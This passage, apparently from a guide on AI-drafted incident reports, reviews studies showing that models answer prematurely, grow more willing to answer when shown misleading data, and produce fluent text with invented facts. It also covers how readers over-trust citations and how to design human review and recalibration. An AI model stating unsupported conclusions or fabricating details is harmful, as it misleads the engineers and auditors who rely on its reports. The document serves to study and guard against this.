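The trained agents were right in 31.6% of their answers when they had good evidence and in 8.4% when they had none. Training made them more selective, but Search-R1 often didn't answer when it could have. The rates also depend on the method of counting, and an appendix on the timing of answers gives 76.5% for the trained agents' premature answers. These are small models, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current frontier agent. The gap in accuracy is a good reason to check whether any record settles a question before accepting the agent's answer.

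Misleading evidence may be more dangerous than missing evidence. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions such as whether Bitcoin would be higher in 30 days. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal varied the market data shown beside the question:

| Data shown | Share of responses that gave an answer |
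|---|---|
| A few basic figures | 24.5% |
| A full panel of real indicators | 37.6% |
| The same panel with indicators from another date | 38.3% |
| A panel in which every number came from another date | 36.8% |

False numbers therefore increased the likelihood of an answer about as much as real ones did. In an incident, many irrelevant measurements might similarly make an agent more likely to name a cause.

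The evidence for this is limited. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, though he has released the code, data and model outputs. Three Claude models accounted for nearly all the effect, while four models never answered and three almost always did. The scoring is also harsh, because it counts an answer of "about 50%" as a failure to decline. In a related test, models shown a full panel answered 54.0% of the time, but they gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50% only 7.5% of the time. Most answers were therefore hedged, which is arguably a reasonable reply to an unpredictable question.

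In that related test, Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether anyone could know the answer, and the share of answers fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. A similar instruction would be easy to try with an incident agent, which could decide whether the records can settle a question before it writes the claim.

### What a reviewer needs to see

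A reviewer can't judge C5 from its text and a link to R6. The screen should show, next to each claim:

- the cited passage as the system stored it, with the lines around it
- the status of any query behind the claim, such as "timed out"
- other records on the same question, especially any that contradict the claim
- the possible decisions: publish, reword, or leave unresolved.

The reviewer should see the agent's stated confidence only after making a first decision, because seeing it earlier may discourage checking. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence scores. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer,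 so she wouldn't need to.

Annotators needed ten minutes per sentence to check research reports. At that rate, reviewing one difficult claim would take about twice as long as Google's analysts needed to write a short summary from scratch. The release rule saves time mainly by letting simple claims like C1 through without a full review.

People should still check a random sample of the claims that passed. If they find no errors in 60 claims, each from a different incident, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). Claims about customer impact or the absence of harm are too important to check only by sampling. The team can also add a few claims it knows to be unsupported, such as C3, to measure how many errors the reviewers miss.

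### Readers trust citations they do not open

The team can't leave the checking to its readers, because citations increase trust even when they are bad. In an experiment with 4,927 US participants, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that references made people trust AI-written search answers more, and that broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones. Highlighting the model's confidence in colour lowered trust, whether that confidence was high or low.

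Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask their own questions and showed them answers with zero, one or five citations. One citation raised trust about as much as five. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, in contrast to Li and Aral's result, perhaps because many of the random links were obviously unrelated to the question. Participants checked the citations of only 193 out of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. They put less trust in the answers they checked, but doubt may have led them to check.

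People usually don't open the sources cited in AI-written answers. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with an AI-written overview. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports higher rates for chatbots in a user study, though they were below 25% on every system. On ChatGPT, users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Readers might therefore check an incident summary more often if hovering over a citation showed the cited log line.

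None of these experiments used incident summaries, and auditors and engineers may check more often than people searching the web. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence labels and sources had small effects on how people judged an answer, and that these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Readers of an incident summary may wait months to learn whether it was right, or may never learn.

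### Whether a model should write the report at all

Some engineers object to AI-written incident reports even if the facts are right. Lorin Hochstein argues in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026) that people discover what they don't understand by writing. An engineer who reads C3 in a fluent draft can accept it without thinking it through. If she had to explain it in her own words, she would have to describe how the release exhausted the pool, and might notice that nobody had measured it.

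Hochstein also considers these reports riskier than AI-written code. Tests can expose bad code, and a bad diagnosis fails to end the outage, but a wrong report has no immediate consequence that would reveal the error. He adds that models won't talk to the people involved, and that someone who uses a model to save effort is unlikely to check its work carefully. He doesn't object to using models to gather the data.

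Defenders of model-written drafts say they save work and make reports more uniform. Kramer and colleagues conclude that a model's draft reduces analysts' effort and makes summaries more readable and consistent, although the time saving they measured was not statistically significant. Datadog's *How We Optimized LLM Use for Cost, Quality, and Safety* also names consistency between postmortems as a goal, but warns that polished text can contain invented facts. Datadog found that the fields incident responders fill in by hand tend to be more accurate but can quickly go out of date, so human input isn't always better.

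*What does using AI for post-mortems actually mean?*, a post by the vendor incident.io, takes a position between the two, recommending that teams automate the collection of material but leave the conclusions to people who can defend them. Both companies sell incident software, so they have a financial interest in automation. Hochstein offers an argument but no measurements of how much teams learn from writing.

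The two sides are partly discussing different documents. A three-sentence notice for managers mostly reports times, actions and impact, which a support check can test. A postmortem also has to explain why the incident happened and what the team should change, and part of that explanation may come from conversations that left no record. The agent could reasonably draft the timeline and list the open questions, while an engineer who worked on the incident writes the causes and lessons before reading any draft of them by the agent.

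### When to test again

A threshold is valid only for the conditions in which the team set it. Chen and colleagues name a different model, a different way of splitting text into claims and even differently worded questions as changes that can break the conformal guarantee. For incident summaries, at least four changes should trigger a new calibration test:

| Change | What can go wrong | How to retest |
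|---|---|---|
| Model | A confidence of 0.90 may no longer mean the same reliability | Run the new model on stored incidents and label its claims |
| Prompt | The agent may write different claims or state its confidence differently | Run the new prompt on stored incidents and label the claims |
| Log format | A timeout may look like an empty result, or a field may disappear | Check that the agent reads the new format correctly, then test on converted or new records |
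| Incident type | The agent may make mistakes that no past incident revealed | Collect and label incidents of the new type |

Stored records make the first two tests fairly quick, because the team already knows how those incidents turned out. A new type of incident takes longer. The conformal method can't guarantee an error rate of 10% or lower until the team has closed at least nine cases of that type, so a person should review every claim until then.
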